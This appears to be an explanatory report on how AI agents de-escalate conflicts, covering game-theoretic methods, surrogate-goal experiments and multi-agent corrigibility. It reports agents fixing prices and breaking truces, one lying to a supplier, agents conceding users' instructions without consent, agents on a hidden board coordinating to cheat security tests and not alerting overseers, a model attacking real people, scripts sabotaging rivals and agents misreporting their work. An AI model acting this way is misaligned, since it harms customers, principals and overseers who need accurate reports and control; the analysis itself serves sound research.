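Against an opponent that always defects, the forgiving agent averages 0.67 points a round, compared with 1 if it played tit for tat. The opponent averages 2.33 instead of 1, but it could have had 3 by cooperating. Forgiveness at this rate therefore reduces how much the opponent loses by defecting, but doesn't make defecting more rewarding than cooperating.

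The safe rate also varies with the setting. If the probability of another round is *p*, the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3*p*), which is about 26 per cent when *p* is 0.9 and zero when *p* is 2/3. Raising the temptation from 5 to 6 would also reduce the limit to zero. A developer therefore can't train an agent to forgive at one fixed rate and expect that rate to be safe everywhere.

In contrite tit for tat, which goes back to work by the economist Robert Sugden in the 1980s, an agent that has defected without cause accepts one retaliation without answering it. The strategy doesn't forgive at random. In the table, A knows that its own software did the damage, so it doesn't retaliate for B's defection in round 3, and both cooperate from round 4.

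This works only if the agents agree on what happened. If B wrongly believes that A killed its job, B retaliates, and A sees an unprovoked attack. A rival could also invent a grievance so that it can attack without retaliation. The best protection is a shared record of who changed what, so that an agent accepts punishment only for damage it can find in that record.

### Osgood's small steps

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of the Cold War that limits what each side risks. One side announces a small concession, makes it on schedule and invites the other to respond with one of its own. The first side keeps its ability to retaliate throughout. It can make a larger concession next if the other side reciprocates, and it stops making concessions if the other side doesn't.

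Suppose an agent has a claim worth 100. It first concedes 2, then doubles the concession each time the rival reciprocates. After five rounds, it has given up 62 and received a concession in each round. A rival that takes the first concession and offers nothing in return gets 2.

Without an announcement, a rival might not notice a concession or might mistake it for an error. The announcement also addresses the objection that any concession looks like weakness, because it tells the rival in advance how small the step is and what would end the series. This won't persuade every aggressor, but small steps and a clear stopping condition limit what an aggressor can take.

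President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did. The Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before, so they might have reached an agreement anyway.

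### Deflecting a threat

Forgiveness and small concessions work only if the other side has time to respond, and a single large threat may leave no time. For such cases, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving an agent an extra goal for rivals to threaten. In the original example, someone who fears being killed comes to care just as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and if bargaining fails, the sphere is made but nobody dies.

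*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a business example. Bob runs a business through an AI agent. Alice wants him out of the local market and is prepared to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him if he stays. Before she makes any threat, Bob tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending it on the advertisements, and he lets her verify this instruction.

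Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 40 per cent of the time. Leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and gain Alice $300, while the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000.

| | Alice threatens advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (40%) | Bob −$500, Alice +$300 | Bob −$500, Alice +$300 |
| Agent refuses (60%) | Bob −$1,000, Alice −$100 | Bob $0, Alice −$100 |
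| Average | Bob −$800, Alice +$60 | Bob −$200, Alice +$60 |

Alice does equally well with either threat, so Bob needs to give her a small reason to choose the harmless one. If his agent gives in to the advertising threat only 39 per cent of the time, that threat brings her an average of $56. Burning money then becomes the better threat, so she threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves. If the agent refuses, she burns the money to show that she keeps her word, and Bob's business is unharmed.

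Bob still loses the market 40 per cent of the time. Baumann accepts that a surrogate goal does nothing to prevent extortion, and suggests combining it with other defences. The surrogate goal changes only the damage done when neither side backs down.

One objection is that harmless threats might be easier to make. Death threats are illegal, for example, but threats to make a platinum sphere are not. Baumann therefore wants the new threat to be exactly as attractive as the old one. If it is more attractive, extortion increases. If it is less attractive, extortionists have a reason to punish agents for adopting surrogate goals, and they would target what the principal really values. Making Alice risk the same $100 either way is meant to keep the two threats equally attractive. But prices and laws change, and Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side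 usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

Bob might be tempted to fake the goal and have his agent ignore threats to burn money, but if Alice found out, she would go back to the advertisements. An agent with a real surrogate goal cares about the platinum sphere, so it has a reason to hide this from extortionists. Baumann proposes either announcing the goal before adopting it or building it in from the start. An extortionist might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as one that treats a larger sphere as worse, so that the extortionist can raise the stakes without threatening the original goal.

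### Building surrogate goals into language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to give in to threats of burning money exactly as often as to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat at the same cost to the threatener. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in one version and to burn its own money in the other.

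They compared four methods. In the first, they explained surrogate goals in a simple prompt and asked the model to adopt one. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to respond to people threatening to burn their own money as a model had responded to ordinary threats. The third used three separate calls to a model. One call checked whether the text contained a threat by someone to burn their own money, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the last answered the rewritten version without access to the original. The fourth was the same, except that they fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

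The researchers scored each method by sampling 20 answers per scenario and averaging the squared difference between how often the model gave in to the new threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A good method should leave the model's behaviour unchanged in these scenarios.

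| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, answer only | Much worse | More than 10 points |
| Simple prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three separate calls | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-call method because it had the fewest side effects. If the first call finds no threat to burn money, the model answers as if it had no surrogate goal. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not lower GPT-4's. But with the three-call method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

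The models' starting behaviour was partly artificial, because the researchers told them to ignore empty threats and give in to highly effective ones. They added these instructions after early trials in which some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to empty threats as readily as to real ones. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, so all the models are also old now.

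The larger gap in the experiment is that no threatener took part. It shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but not that a rival would believe this and choose the harmless one. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign. It isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a much better test of whether surrogate goals protect anyone.

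### Making the clash harmless for both sides

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how delegates play that leaves no principal worse off, no matter how the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, using the example of two fictional countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand it. If both countries send armies to back their demands, they fight a devastating war.

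The countries can agree to tell their delegates to send a political leader instead of an army, and to treat a clash between leaders as being as bad as war. The delegates then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. Each country must give this instruction only if the other does, because an unarmed country facing an army would lose.

Suppose the payoffs are those of the chicken game, except that two leaders who both demand the desert share it for 3 each instead of getting −9 each. If each delegate demands the desert one time in six, each country's average rises from 2.67 to 3. Neither country needs to know that rate, because the only outcome that changed is better for both.

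The instruction to dread the harmless clash is essential. Without it, both delegates would always make demands, because demanding would bring a better result whatever the other did, and each country would always get 3. A country that expected its delegate to win 5 would reject that arrangement. Keeping the delegates' incentives the same lets two countries agree even if their expectations are incompatible.

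Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a way to do this without misleading incentives for delegates. The players promise never to actually clash, then write down their moves in the chicken game and reveal them together. If both have written "insist", they pay a total of 24 to an outside investor, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a real clash. An investor who expects each player to insist one time in six would pay up to 2/3 in advance for this contract. The players split that payment equally, which again raises each player's average to 3. The investor must have no influence over the game, and the players must not learn the price until they have moved, since they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a clash is.

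These arrangements rest on promises that someone must be able to check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe improvements in which the other side could detect any broken promise by watching the game. This approach suits agents whose instructions are private but whose actions are logged.

### A guarantee for programs that can read each other

If there are many safe improvements, the parties may insist on different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

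In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. The numbers are the payoffs to A and B.

| | B chooses slot 1 | B chooses slot 2 | B chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A suspects that B's program will push for slot 2 but give way to a program that always chooses slot 1. So A submits a program that always chooses slot 1. B reasons the same way about A and submits one that always chooses slot 2. They never meet, and both get 0, even though each could read the other's program.

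DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. Each program first works out what the two stubborn programs would do. If those two would fail to agree, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead, and the two pick an outcome on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, the programs keep the stubborn choices.

Suppose A lists every outcome that gives B exactly 1 and A at least 1, including lotteries between slots. B lists every outcome that gives A exactly 1 and B at least 1. The only payoff on both lists is 1 for each of them, so they meet in slot 3.

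This doesn't reward stubbornness, because A's list never gives B more than the 1 that B would have got by conceding slot 1 at the outset. A can also still get 3 if its opponent gives way. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to do worse by adding such outcomes to its list, whatever program it was going to use. If both players add them, each gets at least the lowest payoff it would receive in any outcome on the Pareto frontier. That payoff is 1 instead of 0 in the scheduling game, and 1 instead of −9 in the chicken game. The guarantee doesn't cover higher payoffs, because players with some beliefs would refuse anything better.

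Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton set out the assumptions in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Both sides commit independently, each can verify the other's commitment perfectly, and each knows the other's payoffs and possible strategies. Neither expects that offering a fallback will make the other bargain harder.

The last assumption can be disputed. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni writes that the published procedure "invites exploitation" because it offers the fallback unconditionally. A rival that gets the fallback whatever it demands has little to lose by demanding more. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to rivals that don't become more aggressive in response. DiGiovanni expects this to work but has not confirmed it formally.

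A similar worry applies to every method that makes conflict less damaging. An agent that would have demanded half of a prize might demand 60 per cent once it knows that a clash will do little harm. DiGiovanni replies that agents should make the same demands they would have made if the other side had refused to take part. In one example, one AI system demands 50 per cent of the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80 per cent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With a safe improvement, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they fight without the device.

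### What the other side has to believe and know

All these methods depend on the other side, though some ask much more of it than others.

| Method | What the other side must believe | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiving one defection in three | The agent will punish most defections | The agent's past moves |
| Contrite tit for tat | The agent will stop after one punishment | Who defected first |
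| Osgood's small steps | The agent can still retaliate | What the agent has promised and done |
| Surrogate goal | The agent will respond to the harmless threat as it would to the real one | The surrogate goal, before choosing a threat |
| Safe instructions to delegates | The instructions bind both delegates | The other side's instructions |
| Programs that renegotiate | The program will run exactly as written | The program and everyone's payoffs |

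Today's agents can meet the requirements in the first three rows if they share a reliable log. The other three methods require promises that outsiders can verify, which is difficult with a neural network. A surrogate goal built from three separate calls might be easier to inspect than one trained into a model, but the owner could switch it off right after the inspection.

### Hostile, confused or unknown

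An agent can safely leave a conflict with a hostile opponent if a further attack would gain the opponent nothing. It can copy its work somewhere the opponent can't reach and then leave, or it can stop attacking, keep its defences up and refer the dispute to a human. It can also accept a truce in which each side gives something up only after checking that the other has done the same. Surrogate goals help if the opponent wants a concession, but not if it wants to do harm, since a spiteful rival would choose the advertisements over burning its money. It is unsafe to stand down without protection or to make a fallback offer that doesn't depend on the opponent's demands.

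If the opponent is confused, retaliation is the main danger. The agent can pause, leave a note explaining what it is doing, forgive an occasional defection, or make a small, announced concession. If its own mistake started the fight, it can say so and accept one retaliation. Surrogate goals and renegotiating programs are of little use here, because a confused opponent isn't making a threat and probably hasn't read the agent's code.

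Often the agent can't tell whether its rival is confused or hostile, and the size of the concession then matters more than the agent's judgment about the rival. Suppose the agent would lose 30 by continuing to fight. A confused rival would stop eight times out of ten after a concession, and a hostile one never would. If *q* is the probability that the rival is confused, conceding 2 is worthwhile when 0.8 × *q* × 30 is more than 2, or when *q* is above about 8 per cent. Conceding 20 is worthwhile only when *q* is above about 83 per cent.

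A hostile rival could learn this rule, pretend to be confused and collect the first small concession repeatedly, perhaps from a new account each time. The agent therefore needs a limit on what it will concede in the whole dispute, not just to each rival. Once it reaches that limit, it can still stop attacking, protect its own work and wait for a human to decide.

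## Who pays when agents make peace?

An agent that limits its concessions protects its principal from a rival, but a settlement can still hurt people outside the dispute. When sellers make peace, for example, their customers may pay higher prices. Agents can also reach settlements that harm their own principals or the people who supervise them.

### Price wars and customers

Suppose two sellers buy a product at 10 and serve 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to 20. If the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 10 and neither makes a profit. If they agree on a floor of 15, they earn 5 on each sale, or 500 between them. In the table, each buyer's gain is 20 minus the price.

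| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The price floor moves 500 from the buyers to the sellers without creating any value, so the price war is mutually destructive only if we leave out the buyers.

A price floor can also be wasteful. Suppose half the buyers would pay no more than 12. At a price of 10, all the buyers buy, and their combined gain is 600. At 15, that half buys nothing, the sellers earn 250, and the remaining buyers gain 250. The total falls to 500, so in this case the peace between the sellers leaves everyone off the frontier.

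Selling below cost is different because it can't last, and because it can do harm overall, even counting what buyers save. At a price of 8, someone who values the product at 9 will buy it, although it cost 10 to supply. A seller may also be trying to ruin its rival. Suppose the richer seller serves everyone at 8 for three rounds, the other goes out of business, and the survivor then charges 20. Compared with a steady price of 10, the buyers save 600 during the price war and then lose 1,000 in every round after it. An agent losing money in such a war has good reason to stop, but it doesn't need a truce, because it can raise its own price to 10 even if its rival keeps selling at a loss.

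### Price wars that hold a cartel together

In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that a price war can be part of how a cartel works. In their model, sellers can see the market price but not one another's output, and the price falls both when somebody cheats on the agreement and when demand is weak.

Suppose that in one round out of ten, at random, no buyers turn up for the two sellers above. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether the buyers stayed home or its rival secretly charged 14.99 and took them all. So the sellers adopt the rule that after any round in which one of them sells nothing, both charge 10 for a fixed number of rounds and then return to 15.

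A seller that cheats earns about 500 in one round instead of 250, a gain of about 250. There are ten rounds between wars on average, nine of them profitable, so a seller earns 2,250 per cycle. If each war lasts one round, the seller averages about 205 a round and a war costs it the same amount, which is less than the gain from cheating, so cheating pays. If each war lasts two rounds, the average falls to 187.5 a round and a war costs 375, so cheating doesn't pay.

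Under the two-round rule, neither seller cheats, but a price war still breaks out about every twelve rounds. Both sellers can work out that a lack of buyers caused it. They fight anyway, because cheating would become worthwhile if they skipped the punishment. Porter found a similar alternation between high prices and price wars in the records of an American railway cartel of the 1880s, which was legal at the time.

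Training agents to leave price wars could therefore have opposite effects. If both sellers' agents always made peace after one round, the punishment would be too weak to deter cheating and the cartel would collapse. But agents that can see each other's prices don't need price wars, because they can tell whether sales fell because the street was empty or because the other seller cheated. They can keep the price at 15 and average 225 a round, so collusion may work best in a market with no price wars.

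Software can learn to make such a peace on its own. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs, which could see past prices but could not exchange messages, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher prices. This was an effective way out of the conflict for the programs, but customers paid more as a result.

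### Language models that fix prices

Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. If sellers play such a game only once, the price should fall to cost even with just two sellers.

With a private channel, the agents had set price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would have divided up the market as well as fixing the price.

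This happened in groups of up to eight, which is surprising because large cartels should be harder to hold together. Suppose *n* sellers share the profit equally at the agreed price, and any undercutting ends the agreement for good. A seller who undercuts the others takes the whole profit once instead of an *n*th of it in every round. Colluding pays only if the probability of another round is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 per cent for two sellers and 87.5 per cent for eight.

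Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Visible prices make undercutting less attractive because rivals can see a price cut and match it, and the faster they do, the less the seller gains. With four sellers at 15 and 100 buyers, each seller earns 125. A seller that drops to 14.99 could earn almost 500, but if the others match it before any buyer arrives, it earns 124.75.

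Identical prices don't prove collusion, though. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition had pushed them all down to 10. Anthropic calls what it observed collusion but doesn't give the prices, so it is hard to judge how much buyers would have lost.

Anthropic connects the result to its agents' tendency to do the same thing in the same situation. A seller has little reason to cut its price if it expects its rivals to do the same. If this explanation is right, shops that let the same model set their prices might all charge the same high price without their owners intending it.

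### Cartels on a simulated street

Vending-Bench Arena tests how models treat competitors over a much longer period. In the ordinary Vending-Bench, a model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from one vending machine over a simulated year. In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The rules lead to "price wars and tough strategy decisions", according to a description quoted by Futurism.

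In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a vending simulation. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), their machines stood on a busy San Francisco street, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices once they learned they were competitors.

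One of the deals was a trap. Reece (2026), relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take most of its rivals' customers.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Some of the difference may come from how many agreements each model made.

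These truces were agreements between sellers, and customers were better off when the truces failed. Sol's cut saved a buyer only a cent, but if the other sellers had cut their prices too, the price could have fallen towards $1.50. A developer who rewarded agents for keeping every truce would have trained Opus 5 to collude on prices more reliably.

TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, but later proposed price floors and plans to split up the products anyway. Teaching a model the rules is evidently not enough to keep it from breaking them if doing so still looks profitable.

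Models differ a good deal in how readily they collude. Andon Labs found in June that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena match with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the lab's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The best evidence that a model can learn to refuse to collude comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). It reports that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Opus 5.5's two rivals didn't collude either, but the number of rejections shows that the idea came up often.

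A model could refuse to collude and still make money. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel and finished with $10,530 on average, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone. Its refusal to join cartels can't explain that gap, because those runs had no competitors to collude with.

In one run, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, claiming that its previous distributor had charged about 79% of what Opus had actually paid. It also refused refunds to customers. Opus turned down deals with competitors but did not treat everyone else fairly, so a developer would have to check separately how an agent treats each group its deals affect.

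### What competition law forbids

Real companies whose agents behaved like Opus 5 would be in serious legal trouble. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and American courts accept no excuse for competitors who agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. The Supreme Court decided in 1927 that fixing prices at a reasonable level is no defence. Companies risk fines of up to $100 million, and the people responsible risk up to ten years in prison. The European Union also bans such agreements, along with "concerted practices", meaning coordination that stops short of an agreement.

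Neither system forbids a seller from looking at a rival's public price and deciding on its own to match it. In Anthropic's experiment, the price floors that agents agreed on in private messages would be plainly illegal, but matching prices on a public board might well be legal, even if customers paid just as much.

Price fixing is also illegal when software carries it out. In 2015, a man who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace pleaded guilty in the United States to using pricing algorithms to fix prices with competitors. People had made that agreement and programmed the software to carry it out. It is less clear how a court would treat two companies whose AI agents struck a deal by email without any employee knowing.

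The law restricts price wars much less. In the United States, selling below cost is generally illegal only if the seller has a realistic prospect of recovering its losses by raising prices later. In Europe, the ban applies to companies that already dominate a market.

This changes which exits an agent can use. A truce is often the best result against a saboteur or a confused colleague, but a truce over prices between competing sellers is a crime. Handing the dispute to an arbiter who sets both sellers' prices is no better, because the arbiter would then be running the cartel. An agent in a price war should exit on its own, by raising its price, selling something different or withdrawing, or it should ask its principal what to do. Training that rewards agents simply for reaching agreements would push agents in price wars towards the illegal exit.

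### When an agent gives up its user's instruction

Principals can also lose from a settlement. In the shared-server runs with Mythos 5, each agent had orders to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. In several runs, the agents ended the fight by comparing how well the application ran in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. The Go and TypeScript agents lost to the Rust agent and conceded, which meant abandoning their users' instructions.

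The contest wasn't entirely neutral. In the example Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem fair to the other agents but probably favour Rust. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping".

The losing agents were not disloyal to their users in giving in if the likely alternative was an endless fight. Suppose that software in the right language is worth 100 to a user, working software in another language is worth 40, and wrecked software is worth nothing. An agent with a one-in-three chance of winning the contest can expect 60 for its user. The contest is then better for all three users than an endless fight, and agreeing to it is good judgement. Two of the users were bound to be disappointed whatever the agents did.

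If the Rust agent has chosen criteria that Rust is certain to meet, each of the other two agents can expect only 40. That is still better than a wrecked server, but a more careful agent would have objected to the criteria and asked whether its user cared about speed. A team may want Go because its staff can maintain it, and then a faster version in Rust is little use to them.

A human with authority over the server could have found this out by asking the users. The agents could not have learned it from the contest, because they knew which language each user wanted but not why. If consulting someone would have delayed each user by an hour, an agent that conceded without asking gave up something its user might have kept. A lawyer may recommend a settlement but needs the client's consent to accept it, and the same rule would suit an agent whose instructions leave it no room to compromise.

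Who the agents work for also matters. If all three work for one company, the company may be glad that the best version won. If they work for competitors, the loser's concession helps the winner's employer and hurts its own, and no common employer benefits. An agent that behaves the same way in both cases will therefore be wrong in one of them.

A concession is easier to defend if it can be reversed. An agent leaves the decision to its user if it stops work, keeps its own version and tells the user what happened, but not if it deletes its version because it promised to respect the result. Anthropic treats the contest as part of a broader trade-off, in which giving agents more autonomy reduces human oversight. The agents designed the procedure themselves and bound themselves to its result without ever consulting their users.

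### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some agents have given up their assignments because other agents asked them to, with no benefit to their principal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the evaluation group METR published in August, describes such cases among the OpenAI agents that shared a hidden message board. The news channel i24NEWS reported on the cases in November.

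The agents were looking for a trick that would let them all pass their security tests, and some of their experiments put an agent's own test at risk. Coordinating agents assigned other agents as recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer. Some volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while giving the group information.

One agent still had a very large budget and worried that stopping early would forfeit its chance. After the others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent pressed it to honour its commitment, arguing that the result could save hundreds of others. The delaying agent seems to have decided to go ahead, but Wijk and colleagues aren't sure it did.

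These agents had less to lose than the word "sacrifice" suggests. Many had impossible tasks, and many believed the scoring system would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the answer, so giving up the test wasn't very generous. The agent with a large budget is a stronger example of sacrifice, although it too thought its chances were already spoiled.

Not every agent went along. One proposed an experiment that others then tried. When its own turn came, it estimated that the experiment would probably add little to what the group already knew and had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining its task. It removed its script minutes before submitting its work.

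i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University. Models learn to be agreeable, so repeated requests may wear them down. They have also absorbed countless human stories about solidarity and self-sacrifice. Finally, some training rewards a group of agents for a shared result, which can make it worthwhile to give up one member. Rubin presents these as hypotheses, and the incident can't distinguish between them because all three would produce the same behaviour.

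The appeal to a promise is the most troubling detail for anyone training agents to make peace. A truce works only if agents keep their promises to one another. But an agent can make a promise it has no authority to make, and other agents can then hold it to that promise against its principal's interests. Agents therefore need to learn that a promise to another agent is void if their principal would not have allowed it, even though this makes their promises somewhat less reliable.

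### Agents that follow their peers

Overseers depend on agents to report problems, but an agent that readily defers to its peers may join in their misconduct instead. None of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board alerted the company, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Anderson cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Agents that found it may therefore have used their peers' example mainly to justify cheating they already intended.

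Adding an AI monitor might not solve the problem. Anderson argues that as long as misconduct earns a high reward, training will push agents to hide it better or even to collude with the monitor. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents might be especially easy to persuade, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models.

Groups of agents can be hard to correct even when no agent is misbehaving. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) starts from an earlier result about a single agent that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is corrigible, meaning open to human correction, if it values waiting at least as much as either alternative.

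Suppose an agent thinks a change to a server has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits and a human who knows the truth blocks the change when it is harmful, the average rises to 6, so uncertainty about what the human wants gives the agent a reason to wait.

The reason weakens if the human makes mistakes. In the paper's model, the human approves an action worth *u* with probability

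*e*^(*u*/*β*) / (*e*^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. If *β* is 2, the human approves an action worth 4 about 88 per cent of the time. If *β* is 4, that falls to 73 per cent. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is corrigible exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*. With *σ* at 4 and *β* at 2, it waits if *μ* is between −4 and 4. With *β* at 4, it waits only between −2 and 2, and outside that range it trusts its own judgement over the human's.

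A second agent can remove the reason to wait even if the human is reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond immediately or wait for its government. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
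| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is switched off, A gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so A is corrigible on its own, and so is B. If both are running and both wait, each gets 6 and neither gains by changing its move. But if A expects B to act, A gets 3 for acting and 2 for waiting. So both acting is also an equilibrium, in which each gets 3 instead of 6.

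Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if all the agents waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would rather not wait. The two systems fail this strict standard because a bad equilibrium exists, even if they would seldom end up there. If *r* is the probability that B waits, A gets 6*r* + 2(1 − *r*) on average by waiting and 4*r* + 3(1 − *r*) by acting. Waiting is at least as good for A whenever *r* is 1/3 or more, so A needs only a little trust that B will wait. If A got 5.5 instead of 4 by acting while B waited, *r* would have to be at least 2/3.

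The paper also identifies a case in which the problem disappears. If the agents share the same true payoff, and the value of both acting is the sum of what each action is worth alone, then a group is corrigible exactly when every member is. But Agrawal and colleagues found that groups could become incorrigible under several other ways of combining the two values. In practice, the values of actions often don't add up. For example, two repairs to a server might each work alone but break it together.

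Trust between agents can make them easier or harder to correct, depending on what they trust one another to do. In the example of the two countries, each system needs to believe that the other will stop for a human, and that trust makes both easier to correct. The agents on the message board also relied on one another, but they took their peers' conduct as a reason to keep going and became harder to control.

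An overseer could also change the payoffs. If A got at least 3 for waiting while B acted, and B had the same protection, neither would have a reason to act first, even if they didn't trust each other at all. On a shared server, a company might do this by freezing the disputed files for everyone as soon as one agent asked for help.

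## How can de-escalation be measured?

No single number measures de-escalation well, because an agent can stop fighting in ways that hurt its principal, its rival or people outside the dispute. A good test also has to include situations in which the agent should keep fighting. The best-known tests of how agents cooperate lack such situations and rarely begin with a conflict already under way.

### Five steps behind one truce rate

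An agent can fail to leave a conflict properly at any of five steps: noticing the conflict, choosing to stop, actually stopping, repairing the damage it did, and telling its principal what happened.

Suppose two agents each end 64 out of 100 conflicts. The first notices only 64 of the conflicts but stops fighting in every one it notices. The second notices 96 and stops in two-thirds of those. They have the same success rate but need different training, because the first has to learn to investigate interference, while the second keeps fighting in some conflicts it has already recognized.

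Real models can also fail to act on information that they give when asked. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

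An agent can agree to a truce but still be attacking through a script it left running. On Anthropic's shared server, some agents wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed a rival's programs. Disguises also make repair harder, because they mislead anyone who later trusts them. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to label its Rust backend as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's scripts would not target it.

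Researchers also can't rely on an agent's final report alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes cases in which Claude Fable 5.2 misstated the numbers its own code used. Researchers therefore need to check a log to tell whether an agent told its principal the truth about a conflict.

Anthropic's four outcome classes record only how a run ended, so a truce that followed a lockout counts the same as one that began with a polite note. A second measure can help explain an outcome, as it did in Anthropic's game-building experiment. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Anthropic also measured how much of each agent's files other agents had written, and found that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had mostly kept to their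 own files, so their higher completion rates may not reflect better teamwork.

### Measures that can be calculated

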